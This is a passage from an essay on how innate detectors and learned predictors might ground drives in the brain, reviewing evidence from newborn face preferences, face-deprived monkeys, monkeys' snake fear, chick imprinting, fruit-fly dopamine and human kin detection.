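*Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) gives the best-developed version of the objection. It starts from David Hume's point that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. A mother sees her baby as something to protect, a predator sees it as something to eat, and nothing in the baby's appearance determines which response is right. The paper argues that sensory data therefore don't contain values, so no general-purpose learning method could extract them, and at least a core set of values has to come from evolution. Byrnes would agree, since this is why his learning subsystem needs rewards from a steering subsystem.

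Tooby and colleagues then argue, more controversially, that a value can't affect behaviour unless something specifies what it applies to. To make a monkey prefer distant snakes to near ones, evolution had to give it some way to recognise snakes, estimate their distance and become more afraid as they get closer. They call the part that recognises snakes "a snake concept, albeit a skeletally specified one".

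They expect the full list of such concepts to be long, because different drives need different standards. An animal could not use one program to choose both food and friends, because it must judge food by qualities such as flavour and friends by qualities such as kindness. They still keep the list as short as they can. Walking, for instance, needs no drive of its own, because it helps an animal reach other things it values.

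The argument shows that a drive needs some specification of its object, but that specification can be much simpler than a concept. A robot's battery cost, for example, needs only a gauge. Tooby and colleagues also expect evolution to keep such specifications simple. They think human attraction uses many cues, but write that a developing circuit for sexual attraction might in principle need only one sensory cue that reliably separates males from females, plus a setting for which sex to prefer. A richer concept could form around that cue later. A circuit that responds to one cue is an innate detector, so their disagreement with Byrnes is smaller than the phrase "innate ideas" suggests.

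It is smaller still because they call a trait innate if it reliably develops across the species' normal range of environments. A concept that every monkey learns from growing up among faces would qualify. This definition is reasonable for a biologist, but it leaves open whether genes can connect a drive to the concept.

### Heritable values

Geoffrey Miller, another evolutionary psychologist, raised a different objection in 2022. He was criticising shard theory, in which Turner and Quintin Pope propose that human values develop from a few simple reward circuits. Miller pointed to studies of twins and other relatives, which find that many human values are partly heritable. He also noted that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise between childhood and adulthood. He argued that heritability should fall if genes only set up crude reward circuits before birth and experience did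 the rest.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic variation:

h² = V(genes) / V(trait)

Researchers can estimate heritability roughly by doubling the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. If identical twins' scores on a measure of traditionalism correlated at 0.6 and fraternal twins' at 0.35, the estimate would be 2 × (0.6 − 0.35), or 0.5.

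This calculation doesn't show how the genes have their effect. Suppose a company sells a thousand household robots with slightly different weights on their curiosity term. A year later, some robots spend their free time in the study among the books, and others stay by the charger. If the weights account for half of that variation, a fondness for books is 50% "heritable" among these robots, although none of them left the factory with a concept of a book. A trait can also depend heavily on genes and have low heritability. People have ten fingers largely because of their genes, but the heritability of finger number is low because most of the variation comes from accidents.

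Pope replied with a rough guess that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values. He saw no conflict with shard theory, because genes can vary the reward circuitry, which acts throughout life. Byrnes thought the rise with age was what one should expect. A child's temperament might make authoritarian ideas appealing, but a sheltered child won't adopt those ideas before hearing them.

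Miller also objected that evolution doesn't have to search a finished brain for a concept, just as it doesn't have to search a finished body for the spine. Genes build slightly different spines, and selection keeps the ones that work. He is right that no search is necessary, but development builds the spine in the same place in every embryo. A connection to a learned concept would have the same advantage only if the concept also formed in a predictable place. Experiments are needed to determine whether any concepts do, and researchers have studied faces the most.

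### Newborns and faces

In 1975 Carolyn Goren and colleagues moved head-shaped boards across the view of 40 newborns, whose median age was nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a board with a face on it than one with scrambled features. Later work found that three dark blobs, two above one, are enough to attract newborns' attention in this way. The review *Face detection mechanisms* reports similar preferences in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face, and concludes that an innate mechanism must be responsible.

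Newborns' preference for face-like patterns may not come from a mechanism for faces. Newborns also prefer patterns with more in the upper half than in the lower half. In 2004 Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues showed them a photograph of a normal face beside one with its features scrambled but still mostly near the top, and found no preference for the normal face. However, the preference for face-like patterns seems to disappear when the blobs in them are lighter than their background. This hints at something more specific to faces, because eyes are usually darker than the skin around them. But *Face perception and processing in early infancy* cautions that reversing the contrast may simply make the patterns harder for newborns to see.

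Newborns' preference for faces also doesn't last. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures find no preference for faces between one and three months of age, then a consistent one after about three and a half months. This evidence fits an innate detector for a crude pattern better than an innate concept of a face, because a scrambled face should not match such a concept and the preference should not vanish for two months.

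### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Two research groups have raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and they came to opposite conclusions. For *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (2008), Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. He reports that they then preferred photographs of human and monkey faces to other pictures and could tell individual faces apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they could easily tell that species' faces apart but had trouble with the other's. Sugita inferred that the ability to process faces does not depend on experience, although experience narrows it.

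Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques by hand, wearing welders' masks to hide their own faces. The monkeys had toys, daily play and moving, furry surrogate mothers, and they could hear and smell other monkeys. Four control monkeys grew up seeing faces.

Brain scans showed robust face patches in the controls by 200 days of age. These are small areas on the side of the brain that respond more to faces than to objects, and they appear in much the same places in every normal monkey. The deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent responses to faces, or none. Yet their areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in roughly the usual places, and their hand areas were larger than those of the controls (an average of 311 cubic millimetres, compared with 202). Shown 19 photographs containing both faces and hands, all four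 controls looked longer at the faces, and all three deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands.

Arcaro and colleagues reexamined Sugita's statistics. His deprived monkeys had looked at faces more than at objects on average, but the difference was statistically significant only in his controls. The results for telling faces apart showed the same pattern. This weakens Sugita's claim considerably, though a non-significant result in a small group doesn't show that the monkeys had no preference. *Face processing in animal models*, a later review, still cites them as evidence of an innate response.

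The experiments also showed the monkeys different things. Sugita compared faces with objects, whereas Arcaro and colleagues used photographs that included hands, which resembled the ones that had fed and played with the monkeys all their lives. Arcaro and colleagues also showed their deprived monkeys no faces before 90 days of age, by which time an early preference could have faded, as it does in human babies. *Face processing in animal models* mentions work with three-week-old macaques, also without experience of faces, that suggests a coarse early response.

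A monkey may well start life with a crude face detector, but it does not develop normal face patches unless it sees faces early in life. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a review from the same laboratory, reports that the deprived monkeys' face areas never reached normal strength, even after they began seeing faces.

The hand, body and scene areas still need explaining, since they appeared in the expected places. Newborn macaques have no face patches, but *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth* found that their visual cortex already contains maps of the visual field. One strip of cortex represents the centre of gaze. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly activate that strip, and the neurons there come to specialise in them. Scenes fill the edges of the visual field and activate other parts of the map. On this account, genes supply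 the map, and where the monkey looks determines what each part of it learns. This innate bias in learning gives learned categories predictable places in the cortex.

Learning from other things may even produce some selectivity for faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from the training data of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The trained network still had units that responded selectively to faces, although they were less specialised than usual.

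### Face areas in people born blind

People who have never seen anything also have face areas. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth felt 3D-printed faces and other objects during a brain scan. Their lateral fusiform gyrus, a strip on the underside of the brain where sighted people's face area lies, responded more to faces than to the other objects. Discover's *Face Selectivity in the Blind Brain* reports that the study included 15 blind and 15 sighted people, and that both groups showed similar patterns of activity.

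Other categories are similar. Bownds (2017), in *Visual category selectivity is innate*, describes a study in which people blind from birth listened to natural sounds and showed distinct patterns of brain activity for faces, body parts, objects and scenes.

That evidence doesn't fully support Bownds's title. The studies show that the areas can develop without sight, but blind adults have spent decades hearing people and touching faces, including their own, so the areas may still need experience to develop. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution*, Arbel, Heimler and Amedi (2022) trained blind adults to recognise faces from images converted into sound. After the training, the fusiform gyrus responded more to the trained faces than to other categories.

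This also makes the results from the blind volunteers easier to reconcile with those from the deprived monkeys. The monkeys could feel their own faces but had never seen a face, and Arcaro and colleagues tested only how their brains responded to pictures. A test by touch might have given a different result.

Maps of the visual field can't fully explain the face area's location if it forms in the same place in blind people who have never seen anything. The study with printed faces suggests that long-range connections to other parts of the brain determine where it forms. At least for faces, this counts against Turner's argument that a circuit wired to a concept's usual location would miss it in a blind person's brain. The evidence again favours an innate bias in learning.

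### Does the midbrain detect faces on its own?

If newborns have a face detector but no face patches, the detector must be somewhere else. The usual candidate is the superior colliculus, the visual area on top of the brainstem that Byrnes assigns to the steering subsystem. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues (2014), in *Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, recorded from 605 neurons in this area in monkeys. The 216 neurons that responded to the images responded fastest to three dark blobs on a bright oval. Le, Le and colleagues (2020), in *A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, took up the proposal that the area contains an innate template for faces.

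Recent recordings complicate that proposal. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus* (2023), Yu, Katz and colleagues showed two macaques 150 images of faces, bodies, hands, fruit and manufactured objects, matched for contrast, size and fineness of detail. Neurons in the colliculus began to favour faces within 50 milliseconds of an image appearing, well before the face patches in the cortex do. A classifier could separate faces from everything else with 80% accuracy using the activity at 60 milliseconds. But when the researchers temporarily silenced the relay that carries signals from the eye to the visual cortex, the colliculus almost stopped responding to images of any kind.

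*Does face detection in the superior colliculus rely on input* suggested another explanation, that losing cortical input on one side might have allowed the opposite colliculus to suppress responses the eye could otherwise have produced. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) tested this in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input* by also silencing the opposite colliculus, and the responses did not come back.

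Silencing the relay cut the average response of 115 neurons by 98%, from 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8. Neurons in the same area still fired normally before eye movements, so they had not shut down. Looming shapes, which should suit the direct route from the eye, drove the neurons no better than still images did. Silencing the primary visual cortex had nearly the same effect when the image fell entirely within the silenced part of the map.

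In adult monkeys, the colliculus apparently can't detect faces without the cortex, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning subsystem. But the cortex's contribution may be basic. Yu and colleagues simulated the simple edge-detecting cells of the primary visual cortex, trained a classifier on their output, and got about the same 80% accuracy. A detector built on those cells would not need a learned concept of a face.

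The finding may not apply to newborns, because Katz and colleagues worked with two monkeys aged 13 to 16. The direct route from the eye to the colliculus might matter more early in life. The colliculus does respond to images in monkeys with long-standing damage to the visual cortex. The behaviour of newborns remains good evidence for an innate detector, but the detector's location is less certain than it seemed a few years ago.

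### Snakes and flowers

Monkeys raised in laboratories are usually not afraid of snakes, while monkeys from the wild are terrified of them. In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let six young laboratory-raised rhesus monkeys watch their wild-born parents react to snakes. Five of the six quickly became almost as frightened as their parents and were still frightened three months later.

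Those monkeys might have learned to fear anything that scared their parents. In 1990 Cook and Mineka tested this with edited videotapes. One group of monkeys saw another monkey react with terror to a toy snake and calmly to artificial flowers. A second group saw tapes edited so that the monkey appeared terrified of the flowers and calm around the snake. The first group learned to fear snakes, but the second group did not learn to fear either object. In an earlier experiment, Cook and Mineka had found that monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

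To test whether snakes are just easier to notice or remember than flowers, Cook and Mineka used the videos of both as cues in a puzzle with food rewards. The monkeys learned equally fast with either cue, so snakes had an advantage only when the lesson was about fear.

This is the clearest case of an innate bias in learning. The monkeys had no fear of snakes before they watched the tapes, so they can't have had a fixed drive already connected to a snake concept. Their brains did have to treat snakes and flowers differently, which probably takes an innate detector for something snakelike, but that detector alone was not enough to frighten them.

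Tooby and colleagues make a similar point about children in American cities, who often fear snakes, spiders and the dark but seldom fear cars, stoves or stairs, which are far more likely to hurt them. This is weaker evidence, because children hear alarming stories about snakes and ride in cars every day without being hurt.

### How much a predictable place would help

Byrnes can accept most of these findings. He thinks genes lay out the large-scale wiring of the cortex and so bias each part towards learning certain kinds of patterns. He denies that genes supply the patterns themselves, and the results from the deprived monkeys support this claim, at least for face patches.

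A bias of that kind makes grounding easier. The small readout described earlier has to learn one weight for each number in the latent state. With 192 numbers, it would need 192 independent examples to determine all the weights, even if the data were perfect. If development confined the relevant concept to eight known numbers, eight independent examples would be enough. That reduction could easily decide whether an animal survives when it has to learn about snakes by meeting them or by watching another animal meet them. But the bias doesn't supply the target that the readout needs to learn those eight weights.

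Having eight possible places instead of 192 might also make a fixed connection easier to evolve. A mutated wire would reach the right place in about one descendant in eight, and selection might preserve it if the wrong connections did little harm.

The objection could apply mostly to concepts of things that every generation has encountered in much the same form, such as faces, hands, bodies, places and perhaps snakes. A predictable place in the brain does not by itself show that a concept is innate, since there is also a region for written words, which people have to learn to read. A drive connected to the face region could respond when Rita walks in, but not to what she implied about Byrnes's intelligence, because the same face is there when she compliments him. Pain in others is an intermediate case. A grimace has a fairly constant shape, and a circuit could perhaps find it in a predictable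 place, but a person suffering quietly may look much like a person resting.

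## Innate detectors as teachers of learned predictors

A circuit that reacts to a grimace or a looming shadow can produce a signal when something important happens, even though it can't recognise an insult. A learning algorithm could use that signal as the target it otherwise lacks. This is Byrnes's main solution to the grounding problem.

### How a detector trains a predictor

One of Byrnes's examples in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is fear of spiders. An innate detector in the brainstem responds to a crude pattern of blobs and movement, roughly "small thing scuttling", and makes the person jittery. The same signal goes to a learned predictor in the learning subsystem, perhaps a small cluster of cells in the amygdala or striatum. The predictor receives many inputs from the cortex, most irrelevant, and learns which ones tend to be active just before the detector fires. Its output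 goes back to the steering subsystem, where it can trigger the same jitters.

Genes can build all this without information about where the brain will store the concept of a spider. They specify the detector, the line from the detector to the predictor, and the line back. Learning only has to find the weights on the predictor's inputs.

The detector can't rely on learned concepts, or the same problem would arise again. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that brains therefore need two sets of sensory processing, one for each subsystem. Taste signals, for example, go to a nucleus in the brainstem as well as to the cortex. Vision may be a partial exception. The monkey recordings described earlier suggest that the adult superior colliculus depends on the visual cortex, though perhaps only for basic signals about edges.

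Byrnes describes the learning rule in words in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety 4: The Short-Term Predictor*. The simplest equation that fits his description is:

weight change = learning rate × (detector output − prediction) × input

The prediction is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If the detector fires without being predicted to, the weights of all the active inputs go up. If the detector was predicted to fire and didn't, those weights go down. In both cases, the weights of inputs at zero stay the same.

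For example, a girl's predictor might have just two inputs, one active when she thinks of a spider and the other when she is in the cellar. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Event | Spider input | Cellar input | Detector | Prediction | New weights (spider, cellar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider scuttles across the cellar floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| The cellar is empty | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 |
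| A spider scuttles across the bath | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| The cellar is empty again | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75, 0.125 |

After the first event, the cellar alarms her as much as the spider does, but the later events separate the two. At dinner, her brother says there is a spider behind her. If the word activates the thought of a spider at a strength of 0.8, the prediction is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. If the jitters start at 0.5, she jumps, although her innate detector hasn't picked up a spider and her genes don't encode what the word means.

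The same arrangement could explain how the sight of food quiets a mouse's hunger neurons, or how a metal lever came to attract rats that needed salt.

Evolution could instead have left the girl to learn from rewards and punishments. But a punishment would indicate only that something had gone wrong, whereas the detector's output shows what the predictor should have predicted. Byrnes expects evolution to use signals like the detector's wherever they are available, because learning from them is much faster. This learning still requires experience. A golfer can learn to flinch at a shout of "Fore!", but probably only after being hit by a ball or two, while a hardwired flinch at a fast-growing blob works from birth.

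### When the predictor should learn

The girl's new fear wouldn't last long if her predictor learned all the time. When her brother mentions the spider, the detector doesn't fire, so the error is −0.6 and the weight on the spider input falls by 0.24, to 0.51. After this one false alarm, the prediction is only 0.41 the next time he mentions it, too low to trigger the reaction she learned from two real spiders.

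Byrnes suggests that the fixed circuit may sometimes get around this by accepting the prediction. The training signal then repeats the predictor's own output, so the error is zero and the weights stay the same. According to *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, this kind of loop can also extend the prediction from a fraction of a second to several minutes, as in "I'm likely to eat in the next 10 minutes".

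The other way is to set the learning rate to zero, or close to it, unless the person is paying attention to what is in front of them. When they imagine or remember a spider, the predictor still produces an output but learns little or nothing.

Attention also affects what the predictor learns. Suppose Byrnes is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears at the edge of his view. The detector fires while the thought of Taylor Swift is the active input, so the weight on that thought jumps from 0 to 0.5. From then on, thinking of her makes him jittery. If learning stops during daydreams, later daydreams without spiders won't correct the mistake.

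Byrnes thinks the detector prevents this by also triggering involuntary attention. It turns his eyes towards the spider and forces his cortex to think about what he sees, which ends the daydream. The predictor then learns from thoughts about the spider, its web or that corner of the basement. The training signal has to last long enough for his attention to move, because the daydream that came just before he saw the spider is the wrong thought to learn from.

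Byrnes calls his case for the detectors and predictors "rock-solid" and feels "pretty good" about the role of attention. He doesn't know how the brain would carry out the attention part, but he suspects acetylcholine, a chemical signal in the brain, is involved. His main evidence for attention's role is that it would make the learning work. Animal experiments provide more direct evidence for other parts of the scheme.

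### What chicks prefer and what they learn

Soon after hatching, chicks, ducklings and goslings learn to recognise and follow a particular object, usually their mother. This is called filial imprinting, and it seems to combine a crude innate preference with fast learning.

Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara (2019) studied the innate part in *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks*. They hatched 12 chicks in darkness, kept them there for two days, and then put each one in a running wheel between a stuffed hen and a box covered with scrambled pieces of another hen. Ten of the 12 ran further towards the intact hen, and on average the chicks did 63% of their running towards it. Other chicks preferred a stuffed duck with a visible head to one with its head covered.

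The preference isn't very specific to hens. In older experiments, chicks approached a stuffed polecat, which is a predator, as readily as a hen. Rosa-Salva and colleagues found that chicks did not prefer a polecat with a visible head to one without, so a polecat's head may not be what attracts them. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* found that chicks hatched in the dark also approach dots that move like a walking animal, even if the animal is a cat.

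Chicks learn something much more specific. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, reports that 15 minutes with a rotating, lit-up red box or blue cylinder produces a preference for that object that lasts at least two days. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed hen, a chick can tell it from another with similar plumage.

Ducklings can also learn abstract relations. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes an experiment in which some ducklings imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape and others on a pair with different shapes. When shown pairs of new objects, the first group preferred matching pairs and the second preferred mismatched ones. A system that stored only a picture of the original objects couldn't do this, but a predictor that reads latent states could.

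The innate preference and the learning seem to depend on different mechanisms. Chicks don't imprint if researchers remove a small part of the forebrain called the IMM before training. Damage to the IMM eliminates a learned preference for a coloured box but only weakens one for a stuffed hen, presumably because the innate attraction to hens survives. A drug that impairs imprinting leaves the innate preference intact.

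In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketched an explanation of imprinting based on a learned predictor for "mommy", cautioning that he hadn't read the literature deeply. In his proposal, a simple detector in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, fires at anything roughly mother-like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. When it fires, it trains the predictor to respond to whatever the bird is looking at. After that window, the error signal stays at zero permanently. The predictor's output reaches the steering subsystem through a known connection, so a fixed circuit there can reward the bird for staying close to its mother.

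The evidence supports the general account better than its details. Chicks can still learn a new preference after imprinting. Those that had imprinted on a green or blue ball came to prefer the other colour after long exposure to it, though in some experiments the first preference later returned. *The power of innate* adds that a preference for a natural-looking object is hard to reverse by exposure to a less natural one.

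The detector may also lie outside the tectum. According to McCabe's 2019 review, measurements of brain activity don't implicate the tectum in the preference for hens. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* links chicks' innate preferences to a network of areas involved in social behaviour, including the lateral septum in the case of moving objects.

There is better evidence that the brain controls when imprinting can happen. Chicks four to six days old normally can't imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can imprint about half an hour after an injection of the thyroid hormone T3.

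The hormone also affects an innate preference. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) showed chicks two red circles, one moving at a constant speed and one changing speed. The chicks preferred the second circle on day one but not on day three. A drug that blocks T3 production removed the preference on day one, and an injection of T3 restored it on day three, but only in females. If the preference guides the learning, it makes sense for the same hormone to control the timing of both.

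None of these experiments shows that the detector supplies a training signal. The usual explanation, the two-process theory, is that the innate preference leads the chick to approach its mother, and the chick then learns from being near her. Some computer models reproduce much of imprinting with the Hebbian plasticity described earlier, which doesn't need an error signal. Byrnes's simple predictor also doesn't explain why chicks that have seen a colour for 15 minutes sometimes work to see a new one, but settle on the familiar colour after an hour.

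Researchers could decide between the two explanations by artificially activating the detector while a chick looks at something it would otherwise ignore. Researchers have done similar experiments in flies and songbirds.

### Dopamine neurons in the fruit fly

A fruit fly's brain sends smell information to the lateral horn, which handles mostly innate reactions, and to the mushroom body, which handles learned ones. On each side of the brain, the mushroom body contains about 2,000 Kenyon cells, and each smell activates a small fraction of them.

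In 2013 Sophie Caron and colleagues traced the inputs of 200 Kenyon cells. Each cell received signals from a handful of the fly's roughly 50 smell channels, and the researchers found no pattern in how the channels were combined. The fly therefore has the same problem as the two-number robot. A given smell activates different cells in different flies, so genes can't specify which connections should stand for a dangerous smell.

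The Kenyon cells connect to a small set of output neurons, which influence whether the fly approaches or avoids a smell. Researchers can identify the same output neurons in every fly, so genes can specify where their signals go. Dopamine neurons provide the training signals. Asterisk reports about 20 types, which respond mainly to the fly's internal state and to some external cues. Each type signals a different part of the mushroom body.

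In 2009 Adam Claridge-Chang, Gero Miesenböck and colleagues used light to activate about a dozen dopamine neurons while flies smelled an odour. The flies later avoided that odour, although nothing unpleasant had happened to them. In 2015 Toshihide Hige and colleagues found a matching change in the circuit. After they paired an odour with dopamine activity for one minute, an output neuron that encourages approach responded much less to that odour.

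Researchers have directly observed the fly's unpredictable representation, its training signal from identified neurons and its output on a known line. The evidence is weaker for the subtraction in the update rule, which slows learning as the prediction improves. The results from 2009 and 2015 require only that the smell and the dopamine occur together. A 2020 wiring diagram of the mushroom body by Feng Li and colleagues shows connections from output neurons back to dopamine neurons. These connections could carry the prediction, but the diagram can't show what they compute.

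Li and colleagues also found some output neurons with additional inputs that don't seem to pass through the Kenyon cells. When a reader suggested that genes might set some of a predictor's starting weights, Byrnes mentioned these inputs and said the predictor could do slightly better than chance from birth if it uses them. He would still bet against such a shortcut in people.

The fly is also an easier case than a brain with a learned world model. The smells each Kenyon cell responds to depend mostly on its random wiring, which stays much the same, so the predictor doesn't have to adjust to a changing representation.

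### Songbirds and a learned target

In songbirds, the training signal itself seems to depend on learning. A young male zebra finch memorises an adult's song and then practises thousands of times until its own song sounds similar.

In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar, Jesse Goldberg and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing adult zebra finches. About half the times a bird sang a certain syllable, the researchers distorted it by playing another sound over it. The neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more than usual after an undistorted one, as if the song had gone better than expected. These neurons seem to signal the difference between a result and a prediction.

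Asterisk describes this as a comparison with the tutor's song, but that part is an inference. The distortion made the syllable different from both the tutor's version and the bird's own usual version, so this experiment can't show which of the two the brain used for comparison.

According to Asterisk, Byrnes's theory is that the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor that judges how well its song matches the tutor's, and then uses that predictor's output to train its singing. One learned predictor would provide the target for another. The first predictor's judgments could be much more detailed than anything in the genes, but its mistakes would carry over to the second, so a finch that memorised the wrong song would train itself to sing that song.

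An innate signal could still help the bird choose which song to memorise. In 2018 Masashi Tanaka, Richard Mooney and colleagues found that certain dopamine neurons in the midbrain of young finches became active when a live adult sang to the birds. Young finches learn poorly from a loudspeaker, but they copied a song played through one when the researchers stimulated the endings of these neurons during playback.

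This is close to the missing experiment in chicks, since an artificial signal made an animal learn from something it would normally ignore. It doesn't show whether the neurons recognise a tutor without any learning, because the young birds had already spent time with other finches.

Songbirds also seem to control when they learn. Asterisk reports that the error signals are strong when a male practises alone but suppressed when he sings to a mate. This resembles Byrnes's proposal to turn learning down at certain times, though his proposal concerns daydreaming and the songbird is performing.

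### A computer model that learns to recognise hands

Babies learn to recognise hands within months, even though hands constantly change shape and rarely stand out in a scene. *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) describes a program that learned to recognise hands from about an hour of video without any labels from people.

The program starts with a detector for "mover" events, in which something moves into contact with a stationary object and changes it, as a hand does when it picks up a cup. The detector needs no concept of a hand or even of an object. The program divides each video frame into small squares and looks for a square that stays still for two seconds, has movement flow in and out within about a second, and then settles with a different appearance.

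About 65% of the image regions that the detector marked contained hands, compared with 16.8% of the regions with the most movement and 0.5% of the regions that stood out most visually.

Ullman and colleagues then trained an image classifier on 2,500 regions marked by the detector, with nearby regions as counterexamples. At first it found only 2% of the hands in new videos, mostly hands that were grasping something, but 97% of the regions it picked out were hands. To find more, the program followed each detected hand for up to two seconds and collected pictures of it in other positions. It also learned where hands appear relative to the face and arms. After three rounds it performed almost as well as a version trained on hands that people had marked in every video.

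The same detector then helped the program learn to tell where people are looking. People usually look at an object as they take hold of it, so the program paired a picture of the person's face at the start of each mover event with the direction from the face to the event. It could then estimate the gaze direction of people it had never seen nearly as accurately as two human observers.

The researchers measured how well a program learned from staged videos. Babies may learn in the same way, an inference supported by evidence that they notice when one object makes another move and like to watch hands handling things. After the first stage, most of the program's improvement came from following hands over time and from the position of the rest of the body, rather than from the detector. The researchers also supplied a ready-made face detector for the gaze stage.

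### What the predictor ends up learning

A detector's mistakes may matter less when they have little in common. In the model, about 35% of the marked regions did not contain hands, yet only 3% of the classifier's first detections were wrong, probably because the mistaken regions were too varied for the classifier to learn to recognise them.

Unlike random mistakes, an innate detector's consistent mistakes can carry over into what the animal learns. Ullman and colleagues predict that if monkeys grow up watching an artificial device move objects, the parts of their brains that respond to hands may also come to respond to the device. Those monkeys would then have learned the concept "thing that moves other things" instead of "hand".

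Under the update rule, the weights stop changing, on average, when the prediction for each situation matches how often the detector fires in it. Suppose the girl's detector fires nine times out of ten when a spider scuttles past but never when a spider sits still, and she sees both equally often. If her latent state has a single number for "spider", the prediction for both kinds settles at 0.45. If she later learns to represent motionless spiders separately, the prediction rises to 0.9 for scuttling spiders and falls to 0 for motionless ones. Her fear now matches her detector's mistakes more closely because she understands spiders better, and she is no longer afraid of a motionless black widow.

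People who fear spiders usually fear motionless ones too, so this simple rule probably leaves something out. The detector might also respond to long, thin legs. Learning might slow down early in life, as it does in imprinting, or the fixed circuit might use the predictor's output often enough to keep the fear going. But none of these would help the girl learn which spiders are venomous, so a harmless house spider that scuttles past would still get a 0.9.

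## Social drives and the feelings of others

LeCun's list of hardwired costs includes the joy and pain of nearby humans. A fixed circuit can detect the pattern a scuttling spider makes on the retina, but another person's joy or pain often makes no pattern that such a circuit could detect, as when a friend's bad news arrives in a text message. Some social drives avoid this difficulty because they depend on something the body can sense directly.

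### Loneliness and touch

In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated adult female mice from their sisters for up to five days and then reunited them for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting. After five days alone, they needed about an hour together before the extra interest wore off. The need for company therefore builds up and subsides much as hunger does.

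The researchers found two groups of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small area at the front of the hypothalamus. One group was active while a mouse was alone and went quiet as soon as a companion arrived. The other group was active during reunions, and some of its cells connect directly to the first group, probably to inhibit it. When the researchers activated the isolation neurons with light, mice that already had company sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where they received this stimulation, so the signal behaves like a cost. Neither hunger nor physical restraint activated these neurons, which suggests they don't just respond to stress.

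The mice seemed to detect company mainly by touch. Some spent three days behind a perforated divider, where they could hear and smell their sisters but not reach them. Afterwards, they interacted about as much as mice that had lived alone. Blind and sighted mice needed company equally. After a reunion, the need for company took longer to subside in mice given a drug that dulled touch.

Liu and colleagues gave mice two tunnels, one lined with soft cloth and one bare. After a day alone, the mice preferred the cloth tunnel. Isolated mice that ran through it 30 times sought less contact with a companion afterwards, but the bare tunnel had no such effect. In one set of recordings, the cloth quieted more than 90% of the 15 isolation neurons. A second strain of mice showed no preference for cloth, so touch may matter less to them.

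A mouse's drive for company can start from touch, without a concept of another mouse, and a piece of cloth can partly satisfy it. An engineer could build a similar drive into a robot using pressure sensors, though a cushion might satisfy it. But touch carries little information about whether the companion is happy.

### How people recognise siblings

People also can't observe family relationships directly, and may estimate them from crude cues. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, argue that a child couldn't learn these cues from scratch, because it would already have to know who its siblings are to discover which cues go with being a sibling. The learning target is missing here too, so they conclude that evolution must have specified the cues.

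They proposed two cues that someone is your sibling. One is seeing your own mother care for that person as a newborn, which only older siblings can do. The other is the number of years you live with that person while growing up. To test this, they asked more than 600 people how much they helped a sibling, how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they thought incest between other siblings was.

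People who had seen their mother care for the sibling as a baby showed high levels of help, disgust and condemnation, however long the siblings had lived together. Among people who had not seen this, all three increased with years together. In 128 pairs of older and younger siblings, having seen the mother care for the baby correlated with helping at 0.32, and at 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. Years together correlated with helping at 0.24, but at only 0.04 after they controlled for having seen the mother's care.

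What people consciously believed mattered less. Years together predicted their responses even when they thought the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

A simple rule with invented numbers shows how the brain could misjudge relatedness. Suppose it sets relatedness to 0.5 if you saw your mother nursing the other child, and otherwise to 0.5 × (years lived together ÷ 18). A boy who has lived with his older sister for nine years would assign her 0.25, although the true figure for full siblings is 0.5. He would assign 0.5 to an unrelated child who had lived with him for 18 years.

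Something like this may have happened on Israeli kibbutzim, where many children grew up in communal groups of the same age. An abstract in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* describes Joseph Shepher's 1971 finding that none of 2,769 marriages among second-generation adults was between two members of the same group. In one kibbutz, Shepher studied all 65 members of the second generation and found no sexual relationships between native adolescents of the same group, although nobody had forbidden such relationships.

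In Taiwan, some families adopted a young girl, raised her with their son, and had the two marry when they were about 16 to 18. According to Shapiro (2013), the anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these "minor" marriages produced fewer children than ordinary ones and led to more divorces and affairs. In a sample Wolf published in 1970, about 24% of 132 minor marriages had ended in divorce or separation, compared with about 1% of 171 ordinary marriages.

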